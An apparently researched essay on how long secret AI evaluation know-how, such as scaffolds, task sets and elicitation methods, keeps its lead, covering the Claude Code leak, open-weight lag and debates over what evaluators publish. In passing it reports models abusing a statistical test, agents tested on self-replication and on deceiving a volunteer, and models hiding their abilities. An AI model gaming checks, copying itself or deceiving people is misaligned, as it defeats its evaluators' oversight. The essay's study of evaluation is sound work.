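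(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Its best run took 8.7 days on eight GPUs, or at most about 1,700 GPU-hours, well under what Epoch AI allowed. More computing power therefore doesn't explain why Fable 5 did so much better here.

The type of problem probably explains the record, which came from many small adjustments to the training procedure. A model could test each adjustment separately and keep the ones that worked. Prime Intellect reports that nearly every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones, and that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The better models ran more careful experiments, for example by repeating borderline tests and retrying rejected ideas after changing the rest of the procedure.

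The rules also made it harder to claim a record by luck. A model could claim one only if its average over eight runs from fixed starting points beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect had tightened the rules after models abused the statistical test in earlier experiments.

Models can also help a lot when people or existing recipes supply the direction. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so poorly at inventing a method, post-trained a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague prompt. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. METR attributed probably more than half of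 the acceleration to AI doing AI research. These findings are consistent with Epoch AI's result, because a company's researchers can choose promising ideas and discard bad results while models do most of the work in between.

### Tasks written by AI

Models write tasks best when a program can check the answers. The coding agent SERA, for example, learned from tasks that a stronger model had written. Owen and Bye also list creating datasets among the parts of AI research that models can already do.

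A model can write such a task without being able to solve it, because planting a fault in a large program is much easier than finding it. A test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards confirms that the task works. Models can also help with checking, as they did in the audit of SWE-Gym and the search for cheating in ExploitGym.

Evaluation tasks need stricter checking than training tasks because a few impossible ones can distort the results of a very strong model. Human builders also struggle with this checking. Epoch AI reviewed eight published benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

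Experts still have to check tasks whose answers depend on judgement or a laboratory experiment, because a second model that agrees with the answer may share the first one's mistake. Models may also be poor judges of their own drafts. In Epoch AI's tests on its staff's real work, they preferred their own output to better human work, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

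AI-written tasks could also worsen an existing bias in benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade. If models can produce thousands of such tasks but very few of other kinds, a large task set may still miss the abilities that matter. Models also cannot supply a human baseline.

### What becomes cheaper

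The cost of a scaffold search is roughly

cost = n × m × (r + v)

where n is the number of scaffolds tried, m is the number of validation tasks, r is the price of running one task and v is the price of checking one answer. Suppose a search tries 60 scaffolds on 50 tasks at $0.50 per run. If a program checks the answers at almost no cost, the search costs about $1,500. If an expert paid $50 an hour spends half an hour on each answer, it costs $76,500.

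Slow checks also cause delays that more money can't remove, because each round depends on the failures in the previous one and the rounds have to run in sequence. If each round needs a one-week experiment, twenty rounds take twenty weeks, and the five rounds that Qian and colleagues' builders typically used would take five.

| Know-how | Effect of current AI systems | What an outsider still needs |
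|---|---|---|
| Prompts and general-purpose scaffolds | weeks of work become hours | access to a strong model |
| Specialised scaffolds, answers checked by a program | nearly as large a saving | 50 to 200 practice tasks with known answers |
| Specialised scaffolds, answers checked by experts | a small saving | expert time in every round |
| Known fine-tuning recipes | less engineering work | data, computing power and people to check the results |
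| New training methods | little saving so far without human direction | good ideas and careful experiments |
| Task sets checked by a program | much cheaper to write | removal of faulty tasks, human baselines |
| Task sets checked by experts | cheaper first drafts | expert review, human baselines |

Most of the savings on scaffolds depend on having practice tasks. Outsiders can use a good published task set to search for a substitute even if the original scaffold stays secret, but if they get only a good scaffold, they may struggle to adapt it to the next model.

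## How long a secret method stays ahead

An outsider with a strong model, fifty practice tasks and a program to check the answers can now build a good scaffold in hours, so keeping such a scaffold secret can't give its holder much of a lead. A secret set of expert-written questions may give a longer one. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of each lead.

### A formula for the lead

A lead ends when an outside group finds the method or an equal substitute, when the method leaks, or when a new model does as well without it. Let n be the number of outside groups working on the problem, h the monthly rate at which each of them succeeds, l the rate of leaks, and o the rate at which new models make the method unnecessary. If the rates stay constant and the events are independent, the chance that the lead still exists after t months is

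e^(−(nh + l + o)t)

and the average lead is the area under that curve:

expected lead = 1 / (nh + l + o)

A rediscovery rate of 0.02 per month means a group has about a 2% chance of finding the method each month, so one group working alone would need 50 months on average.

| | Prompt method | Task set |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups (n) | 20 | 2 |
| Monthly rate per group (h) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Leak rate (l) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
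| Rate at which new models make it unnecessary (o) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Total monthly rate | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Expected lead | 1.9 months | 7.1 months |
| Time by which half of such leads have ended | 1.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Chance that the lead lasts a year | 0.2% | 19% |

The inputs are guesses. The calculation uses twenty competitors for the prompt method because anyone with access to a model can try prompts, and two for the task set because few organisations can pay the experts.

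The chance that a particular cause ends the lead is its rate divided by the total rate. Rediscovery ends 77% of the prompt method's leads and leaks end only 4%, so preventing all leaks would add two or three days. For the task set, new models end 57% of the leads, rediscovery 29% and leaks 14%, and preventing all leaks would add about five weeks.

The guess for o may be too low for task sets. GPT-6 Astra solved all of ExploitBench less than four months after publication, which suggests a rate of 0.25 or more. At 0.25, the task set's expected lead falls from 7.1 months to 3.2.

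The value of o for scaffolds is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues consider that stronger models might design the tools they need on the spot, but think scaffolds are more likely to stay important or become more so. Even then, a better scaffold could make a particular one obsolete.

### Where the assumptions fail

If the rates are constant, a group that has worked on a problem for a year is no closer to solving it than one that started this morning. This assumption is roughly right for a lucky idea about prompts but wrong for a task set, which takes months of steady work. In the invented example, constant rates give the lead a 13% chance of ending in its first month. The real chance would be much lower at first, unless a competitor had started earlier, and much higher once competitors were close to finishing.

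The groups also don't work independently, because they read the same papers and use the same models. If one of them lacks an idea, the others probably lack it too, and a single paper can give it to all of them at once. Suppose that half of all prompt methods would never occur to an outsider (h = 0), and the other half are easy to find (h = 0.04). The average h is still 0.02, but the expected lead is 8.3 months for the first half and 1.1 months for the second. The average lead is then 4.7 months, compared with 1.9 months if every method had h = 0.02. The holder can't easily tell which kind of method it has.

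Outsiders may also find the method and not publish it. If only a fifth of the groups that find a prompt method publish it, a holder who judges its lead by publications will estimate an average lead of five months, when the true average is 1.9. Companies and attackers both have reasons not to publish, so this error is probably largest for the most valuable methods.

An announcement raises h, because it tells outsiders that the goal is reachable and sometimes where to look. If it triples h, the prompt method's expected lead shrinks to about three weeks and the task set's to 4.5 months. Software security fixes show how much a specific hint can help. Open-source developers often publish the code of a fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox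 browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A secret method's lead rarely ends at a single moment. A substitute that works 90% as well may be enough for one outsider and useless to another, so each dated case also needs a score for how well the substitute works.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a debugging file with version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the complete source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, puts the code at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data had been exposed. The leak did not include the weights of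 any Claude model.

Outsiders copied the code to GitHub within hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's copyright requests removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. The requests couldn't remove every version. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) describes copies on a decentralised service that doesn't respond to ordinary legal notices, and a rewrite in Python by the Korean developer Sigrid Jin.

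Jin called the rewrite Claw Code. According to its README, AI agents running on Codex, a product of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, did the whole port of Anthropic's software, from reading the structure of the original to producing working Python code with tests. The README calls the result a "clean-room" rewrite, but that term normally means the programmers never saw the original code, which seems to conflict with the agents having read its structure. It also describes the first version as functional but basic. Tens of thousands of GitHub users bookmarked the project within hours, which shows interest but doesn't measure how well the software worked.

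Less of Claude Code was still secret than the size of the leak suggests. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered it, as Axios notes, and Anthropic had sent a takedown notice in response. An early version had also exposed its code in February 2025. The new information for competitors was mostly about Anthropic's plans, since the leaked code contained dozens of finished features that the company had not yet switched on.

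Much of a coding agent's code has little to do with the model's abilities. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents, including the leaked copy of Claude Code, and found that most of the code in the large products handles safety, the user interface and ways to add extensions. The smallest agent, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines. Its developers reported a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code. This shows how little code a competent agent needs, though not that the small agent is better, because the models and dates differed.

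Other repositories collected the instructions that Claude Code gives to the model, which may have been among the less useful parts of the leak. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated search improved a simple coding agent to 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The gains came from changes to the agent's tools, its long-term memory and the software between the model and the tools, while changing the main instructions alone did not help.

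Barbaste and colleagues also compared versions of eight agents from April and July 2026. In those three months, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, which let users run their own commands at set points as the agent works. Codex also gained a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings, and the open-source agent OpenHands became able to read Claude Code's plugins. Competitors could have made all these changes using Anthropic's public documentation, so the timing doesn't prove that the leak caused them.

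Meanwhile Anthropic kept changing the product. The leaked copy was version 2.1.88, and by July customers were using 2.1.206. A leak exposes one version, and the leaked copy loses value as the owner improves later ones. How fast it loses value depends on how much of the improvement outsiders can see by using the product.

Two leaks in about thirteen months would be 0.15 a month, more than seven times the rate in the invented cases. But Claude Code is a poor guide to other secrets. It is in this comparison only because it leaked, and Anthropic sends it to customers with every release, so each release is a chance for a mistake. Evaluators don't send their internal scaffolds to customers.

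A leaked scaffold does the most harm when it works with any model, because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, the leak could improve many models at once. They suggest that developers could make a scaffold depend on tools available only inside the company. Making it depend on a commercial service gives less protection. For example, Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi, an independent agent, identifies itself as Claude Code so that its users can reach Anthropic's models through their Claude subscriptions.

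### Open copies of closed agents

Benchmark scores can help measure how much of Claude Code's advantage remained after the leak. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists scores on command-line tasks for the same models in the companies' own agents and in Terminus 2, an agent by the benchmark's makers. In runs from May and June 2026, Claude Code led Terminus 2 by 2.7 points with Claude Fable 5, by 4.3 with Opus 4.8 and by 3.6 with Opus 4.7. Codex led by 5.2 points with GPT-5.5. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so chance might explain any one of these gaps, but probably not all four.

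Google's Gemini CLI led Terminus 2 by only 0.4 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and trailed it by 8.1 points with Gemini 3 Pro, so a company's own agent isn't always the best one for its model. Because Terminus 2 isn't a copy of Claude Code, these gaps measure what a public agent still lacked after the leak and can't be used to estimate how much the leak helped.

In 2024, outsiders roughly matched an agent whose code was secret within three weeks of its announcement. On 12 March, the startup Cognition announced Devin, an AI software engineer, and reported that it had solved 13.86% of a 570-task sample of SWE-bench. On 2 April, Princeton researchers released SWE-agent, whose code is open, with a score of 12.29% on the full benchmark. Devin's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

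The Princeton researchers had helped create SWE-bench the previous autumn and had almost certainly begun their agent before Cognition announced Devin, so three weeks understates the time needed to copy it. Other developers started an open copy called OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands, within days of the announcement. Cognition's lead was short mainly because several groups were already close, which is what a large n represents.

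OpenAI announced deep research on 2 February 2025. It searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. It scored about 67% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Staff at Hugging Face gave themselves 24 hours to build an open version and published it on 4 February, with a score of about 55%. Their scaffold ran on OpenAI's o1 because deep research used a version of OpenAI's newer o3 model that nobody else could use.

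OpenAI had also trained its model for this kind of browsing, and that training took others much longer to match. In September 2025, seven months after the announcement, the Chinese company Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model trained for such research. It scored 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's original system. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 43.4%, still below OpenAI's 51.5%.

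| Closed product | Date | Open counterpart | Date | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 12 March 2024 | SWE-agent | 2 April 2024 | 1.6 points on SWE-bench, partly different tasks |
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | Hugging Face's version | 4 February 2025 | about 12 points on GAIA |
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | September 2025 | 8.1 points behind on BrowseComp, 6.3 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam |
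| Claude Code | leaked 31 March 2026 | Terminus 2, not a copy | tested May and June 2026 | 2.7 to 4.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |

How long a lead lasts depends on how small a gap counts as catching up. OpenAI's lead in deep research lasted two days if coming within 12 points counts, and at least seven months if it doesn't. Outsiders copied the software around the model almost immediately but took far longer to reproduce the training. These four cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the products that others copied and nobody keeps a list of those that no one managed to copy.

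### Open-weight models as a limit on restriction

A developer can also restrict access to the model itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The restriction loses its purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough upper bound on how long the restriction is useful. A rival may sell an equally capable model sooner, though that model's safeguards would still stop some users.

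AISI measured this lag for hacking in the summer of 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 from June did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This estimate is for the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model AISI tested, did worse on the main simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even then.

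AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. They were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an outsider could pay for 44 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. Where answers are easy to check, the extra attempts shorten the effective lag.

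*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a similar but slightly longer estimate, based on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability instead. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days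 behind. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

The lag rises by one day each day and drops when a new open-weight leader appears. If a new leader appeared every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 64 days at one release to 164 days just before the next, and average 114. A lag quoted on release day is therefore the shortest in the cycle.

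| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 models | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
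| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI's general estimates come from the findings listed on its *Open-weight models* page. The page also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year or less. That is a better bound for people who can't rent large computers.

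Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared closed and open-weight models using METR's time horizons. The longest tasks that closed models could complete were 1.74 times as long as those open-weight models could complete, and the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Open-weight models were therefore log₂(1.74) ≈ 0.8 doublings behind, or 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months.

*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and the gap between the public and private tests matters most for this purpose. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. If makers of open-weight models do this more, public scores make their models look closer to closed models than they are, and a lag estimated from public benchmarks would be too short to serve as an upper bound. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2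 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a lag of four to seven months, since closed models improved a great deal in that time.

Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a test of the bound. An average lag of four to seven months would put an equal open-weight model between August and November. In October, more than six months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview's 165 on Epoch AI's index. AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its earlier results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made. Paying customers had a shorter wait for a comparable model. GPT-5.5 came within three points of Mythos in April, and by October GPT-6 Astra had passed it with 171.

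The expected gain from a restriction is shorter than the bound, because something else may end it first. If the open-weight lag is L months, and a rival's release or a theft of the weights would end the restriction at a monthly rate r, the expected gain is

(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

With a lag of six months and a rate of 0.1, this is 4.5 months.

### Base rates from outside AI

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, from a survey of 100 American companies, that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. He attributed this to staff who changed jobs, informal contact between engineers, suppliers and customers, patents, and the study of finished products. An average of one year corresponds to a total monthly rate of 0.083, somewhat below the 0.14 of the invented task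 set.

Mansfield's survey measured when rivals had the information, and they still had to build a working copy. That could take years for a factory process, but it takes hours for a prompt or a scaffold, and AI agents now write much of the code. Mansfield's figure is therefore probably too long for software. It is probably more accurate for task sets, because outsiders who know exactly how an evaluator works must still find and pay experts.

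Software flaws are a closer example of rediscovery in the strict sense. In 2017 the American research institute RAND published a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of about 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile, and the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. The first figure corresponds to a monthly rate of about 0.005 and the second to about 0.012, another sign that one constant rate describes these leads badly.

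Herr, Schneier and Morris found a higher rediscovery rate than RAND did in the same year. Their data came from reported flaws in popular software, where many researchers look for the same things at the same time, often for rewards. The flaws RAND studied came from a group that looked for ones others would miss. In the formula, n and h were both larger for the reported flaws.

Even the higher of RAND's rates is tiny compared with the 0.4 that the twenty groups contribute for the prompt method. A large difference is plausible, because rediscovering a flaw means finding that same flaw, while many different prompts or scaffolds can do the same job. Evaluators who conclude from the RAND figure that a secret method stays ahead for years would be overlooking these substitutes. The 2017 rates may also be too low for flaws today, because AI systems now search thousands of projects at once.

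### Know-how that does not travel in writing

Some methods are hard for others to reproduce even after publication. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had already made to work. He found no group that had succeeded using only published articles. Every successful group had been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a move from one laboratory to another, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

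Omissions from the articles weren't necessarily deliberate, because laser builders often didn't know which details mattered. For example, the length of one electrical lead turned out to be important, and some people got it right by copying a working laser before anybody understood why.

Code is very different, because the text itself is what runs. Someone who copied Claude Code's files could run them without understanding any of the design decisions, and an AI agent could translate them into another programming language overnight. But the files don't include a record of what Anthropic tried and rejected, which a competitor would need to improve the next version.

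Training recipes are in between. Claude Fable 5 fell short of a human-designed training method even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. A person would probably have had some of the same trouble, since papers leave out many small choices. A leak therefore doesn't always end a lead. If only half of leaks contain enough to reproduce the method, the effective leak rate in the formula is l/2.

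A stolen task set works immediately, as stolen code does, but the thief doesn't get the skill of making the next one. Models make a set obsolete within months, and the thief then has to write tasks that are hard for the right reason, notice when a scoring program rejects good answers, and judge whether an expert failed because the task was difficult or because the instructions were bad. People learn much of this by reading hundreds of failed runs alongside someone who has done it before. An outsider who wants that skill quickly would do better to hire one of the builders than to steal their files.

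## What evaluators publish and what they hold back

Outsiders need to rediscover only the know-how that evaluators don't publish. In the summer of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, had to decide how much of its own to publish. It had tested whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of themselves on new machines and recover when a plan failed. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents and 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to deceiving a volunteer with a fake email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

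ARC Evals published a full specification of each task, including the instructions, the setup and what counted as success. It explained in general terms how the agents worked but did not release their code or full transcripts of the runs. Kinniment and colleagues did not consider the agents' design a major technical contribution and had aimed only to match the agents already in public use. The agents ran on a basic loop with a command line, step-by-step reasoning and helper agents, so the code ARC Evals held back was the part that outsiders could most easily have replaced.

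Without the code and transcripts, readers could not tell how many of the failures came from the scaffolds and how many from the models. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results do not set an upper limit on the risk, because a better scaffold or some fine-tuning could make the same models more capable agents.

### The case for publishing more

Paul Christiano, who co-authored the study and had helped start the group, argued at the time that it should publish much more, including details of how the agents worked and what they did well and badly.

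He thought that people would find most of these ideas anyway. For example, OpenAI staff had discussed chain-of-thought prompting even before they trained GPT-3. Developers had also independently explored early agent software such as LangChain and AutoGPT several times, and these tools became popular before they worked well. He expected the slow work of adapting models to particular fields to matter more than any general idea. Later evidence supports him on general-purpose scaffolds, which outsiders can now match in days or hours, but there is much less evidence about scaffolds for specialised fields.

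Christiano mainly argued that AI is safer when people better understand what it can do. A company decides how tightly to guard a model by estimating what a thief could do with it, so a company that underestimates its model will guard it badly. Governments also react to evidence of dangerous abilities. The people who work hardest to speed up AI already have a good sense of what models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. Christiano put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from faster progress, which he called a wild guess.

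He also worried that if companies spend billions on training models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents would pile up unused. Once agents become profitable, developers would make those improvements all at once, and abilities would jump when people are least prepared. Faster progress on agents now would use up some of the improvements early and slow progress later.

Christiano put rough numbers on this. Suppose that work on agents speeds up AI by one day now and that this returns g days later. If a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, because researchers and governments will be paying more attention, the net effect is

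g × v − 1

He guessed that g was about 0.5 and v about 2 for technical safety research, which gives a result of zero. He was sympathetic to values of g from 0 to 0.9, which would put the result between −1 and +0.8 if v is 2. He thought v was much higher than 2 for government policy. By this calculation, speeding up agents might do little harm, but whether the effect is positive or negative depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

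### Would someone have found it anyway?

Critics replied that publishing a method does little harm if somebody else was about to find it, but may do a lot otherwise. In 2023 a user set up ChaosGPT, an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. An evaluator who tried this first, in a controlled setting, would only have given people an early warning. But an evaluator who built a much better version, which nobody else would have attempted for years, might have done harm.

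Evaluators rarely know whether outsiders would find the method they are withholding on their own. An evaluator who judges by a typical method will conclude that secrecy is pointless, even though most of its value comes from the few methods that outsiders would not think of.

Evaluators could test whether a method is hard to rediscover by giving a separate team only the headline result and a few weeks to find a method that works as well. If the team succeeds, withholding the method achieves little. Failure would be weaker evidence of difficulty, because a single team may miss something that one of twenty others would notice.

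Companies can also misuse the argument. If each laboratory builds a dangerous agent because it expects the others to, that shared expectation may be the only reason any of them does.

People also disagreed about whether better agents were good for safety in themselves. Christiano preferred agents that solve problems in steps people can read over larger models that do everything internally. A critic predicted that companies would instead train agents from start to finish on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to audit. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so readable steps are a weaker reason to improve agents in public than they were in 2023. The case for publishing results doesn't depend on that reason, because people can want accurate information about today's models and still be careful about publishing the methods.

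METR has since reversed its choice of what to keep private. It described its agents in its 2024 study of GPT-4 and its 2026 comparison of scaffolds, but it now withholds most of its longer tasks. This fits the evidence better, because good long tasks are much harder to replace than general-purpose scaffolds. METR (2025) also published an example safety framework that AI companies could adopt, whose requirements include state-of-the-art elicitation and reproducible evaluations.

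### The case for withholding

People who want to withhold methods can accept nearly all of Christiano's examples, because their argument concerns only the few methods that took rare expertise to develop. Shevlane and colleagues had already asked evaluators to treat those methods with particular care. In a field where only specialists can judge an answer, outsiders without specialists cannot find a good method by trial and error, so a published method would give them the benefit of judgement they lack.

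Such a method also remains usable on later models, and it may elicit little of concern from today's model but a great deal from the next one. People can also apply it to open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. Publication can't be undone, whereas an evaluator who withholds a method can still publish it later.

Withholding a method for even a few months can help if defenders use the time. Suppose an evaluator finds a way to make models uncover a certain class of software flaw, and defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each week. Attackers who got the method after four weeks could still exploit 66% of the flaws, compared with 25% after thirteen weeks. Anthropic used a similar argument when it gave Mythos to selected defenders first and withheld details of unrepaired flaws.

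Withholding a method to give defenders time only works if they hear about the problem, because otherwise they don't know what to repair. The argument for withholding is also weaker where a defence takes years to build, as a new vaccine or a replacement for old industrial equipment might.

The two sides can agree on what they are weighing. Publishing a method brings outsiders' access forward by the secrecy lead, L months. Let a be the harm that attackers do with each extra month of access, b the good that defenders do with theirs, and V the value of letting outsiders check the evaluation. Publication is worthwhile when

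V > L × (a − b)

Christiano believed V was large and L was usually short. People who favour withholding think a is sometimes far larger than b and L is sometimes long. Because L varies so much between methods, a general rule to publish or to withhold will be wrong for many of them.

### How secrecy affects a low score

Outsiders can often confirm a model's success independently, but a failure is much harder to interpret. If evaluators withhold their elicitation methods, readers cannot tell whether a low score came from the model's limited ability or inadequate elicitation.

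Suppose that an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. A strong test would find the ability 90% of the time if it were there, a weak test would find it 30% of the time, and neither would report an ability that the model lacks. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

- 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9% after a strong test
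- 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 41% after a weak test
- 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.5) ≈ 29% if the outsider thinks that either test is equally likely.

If a developer tested its model well but kept its methods secret, outsiders would put the risk at 29% instead of 9%, and the developer would get no credit for the effort. A developer that tested badly would look better than it deserved. Secrecy therefore weakens the incentive to test well, even if every developer reports its scores honestly.

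Much of what evaluators leave out has nothing to do with security. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic item needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Few evaluators would have a reason to hide these. In 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Most of these benchmarks test ordinary abilities, but evaluators of dangerous abilities could supply the same basic details at no risk.

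A developer can also show that a secret scaffold is strong without publishing it. It can run the same model in the best public scaffold and report both scores, or run its own scaffold on a public benchmark where others have posted results. If the secret scaffold scores lower than a public one, readers will know that the elicitation was weak. A good score on a programming benchmark is less reliable evidence of the scaffold's strength in a specialised field such as virology, because the scaffold may lack what that field needs.

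### Standing in for the attacker

How strong the elicitation needs to be depends on whom the evaluators are worried about. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes human-bounding elicitation, in which evaluators stand in for a person who might misuse the model. If the evaluators have at least as much skill, labour and know-how as that person, the best performance they can get from the model is an upper bound on what that person could get. A model that hides its own abilities is a separate problem and needs other methods.

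In Redwood Research's example, the evaluators are 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors outnumber the likely attackers, and each contractor is probably more skilled. In specialised fields, though, one expert may know something that none of the 100 contractors would discover.

Attackers also improve as others publish better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. Evaluators can read the same publications, so a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests periodically and respond if the results get worse. It cannot do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can keep improving. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

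Under this approach, an evaluator's private methods are a safety margin. Suppose that public methods get a model to 45% on some test, an attacker's private method gets it to 50%, and the evaluator's gets it to 60%. The 60% is a valid upper bound on what this attacker can do. If the evaluator publishes its method, the attacker can combine it with their own and might reach 65%, so the published 60% is no longer an upper bound.

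Sharing methods privately among evaluators avoids this problem and raises every evaluator's bound. It helps small groups most, since otherwise they might know less than a well-funded attacker. The public still cannot check whether evaluators know more than attackers, so someone independent has to review the methods and vouch for them.

### Who gets to see the know-how

Developers and evaluators can use several arrangements between full publication and complete secrecy.

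| Arrangement | Know-how disclosed | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM reporting standard | elicitation methods, budgets, sample prompts and tasks | the public, or an independent body for sensitive details |
| Access levels for outside evaluators | the model, and at higher levels its internals and the developer's own test results | evaluators whom the developer has chosen |
| Cryptographic commitment | nothing at first, later the tasks or methods | an auditor whom the evaluator has chosen |
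| EU Code, full report | a description of the elicitation, the tasks and samples of the model's work | the EU's AI Office |
| EU Code, public summary | general descriptions of results and safeguards | the public |

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, developed it with advice from 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. To earn half a point for elicitation, a developer must list how it prompted the model, how many answers it sampled, and which tools and scaffold it used. The full point also requires details such as the data used for any fine-tuning, the process for designing prompts, and the limits on time and tokens. A developer that used a public scaffold can name it instead of describing it.

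Under STREAM, developers may omit sensitive details without losing points if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. The public then learns that someone has checked the elicitation method but doesn't learn what it was. STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a full description of a weak test can still earn a top score. Only one of its many criteria covers elicitation techniques, so a report that omitted them could still score well.

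Reporting the staff time spent on elicitation is particularly useful because it shows how hard the evaluators tried but reveals almost nothing about their methods. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, or about 1,900 hours. Readers could compare this figure with the effort they would expect from an attacker, as human-bounding elicitation requires, but nobody could build a scaffold from it.

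Giving outside evaluators access to the model lets them apply their own know-how instead of judging the developer's. Charnock and colleagues pair black-box, grey-box and white-box access with increasing amounts of information and time. Evaluators with black-box access learn little beyond the model's answers, while those with white-box access also get comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested the model. Evaluators also need time, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

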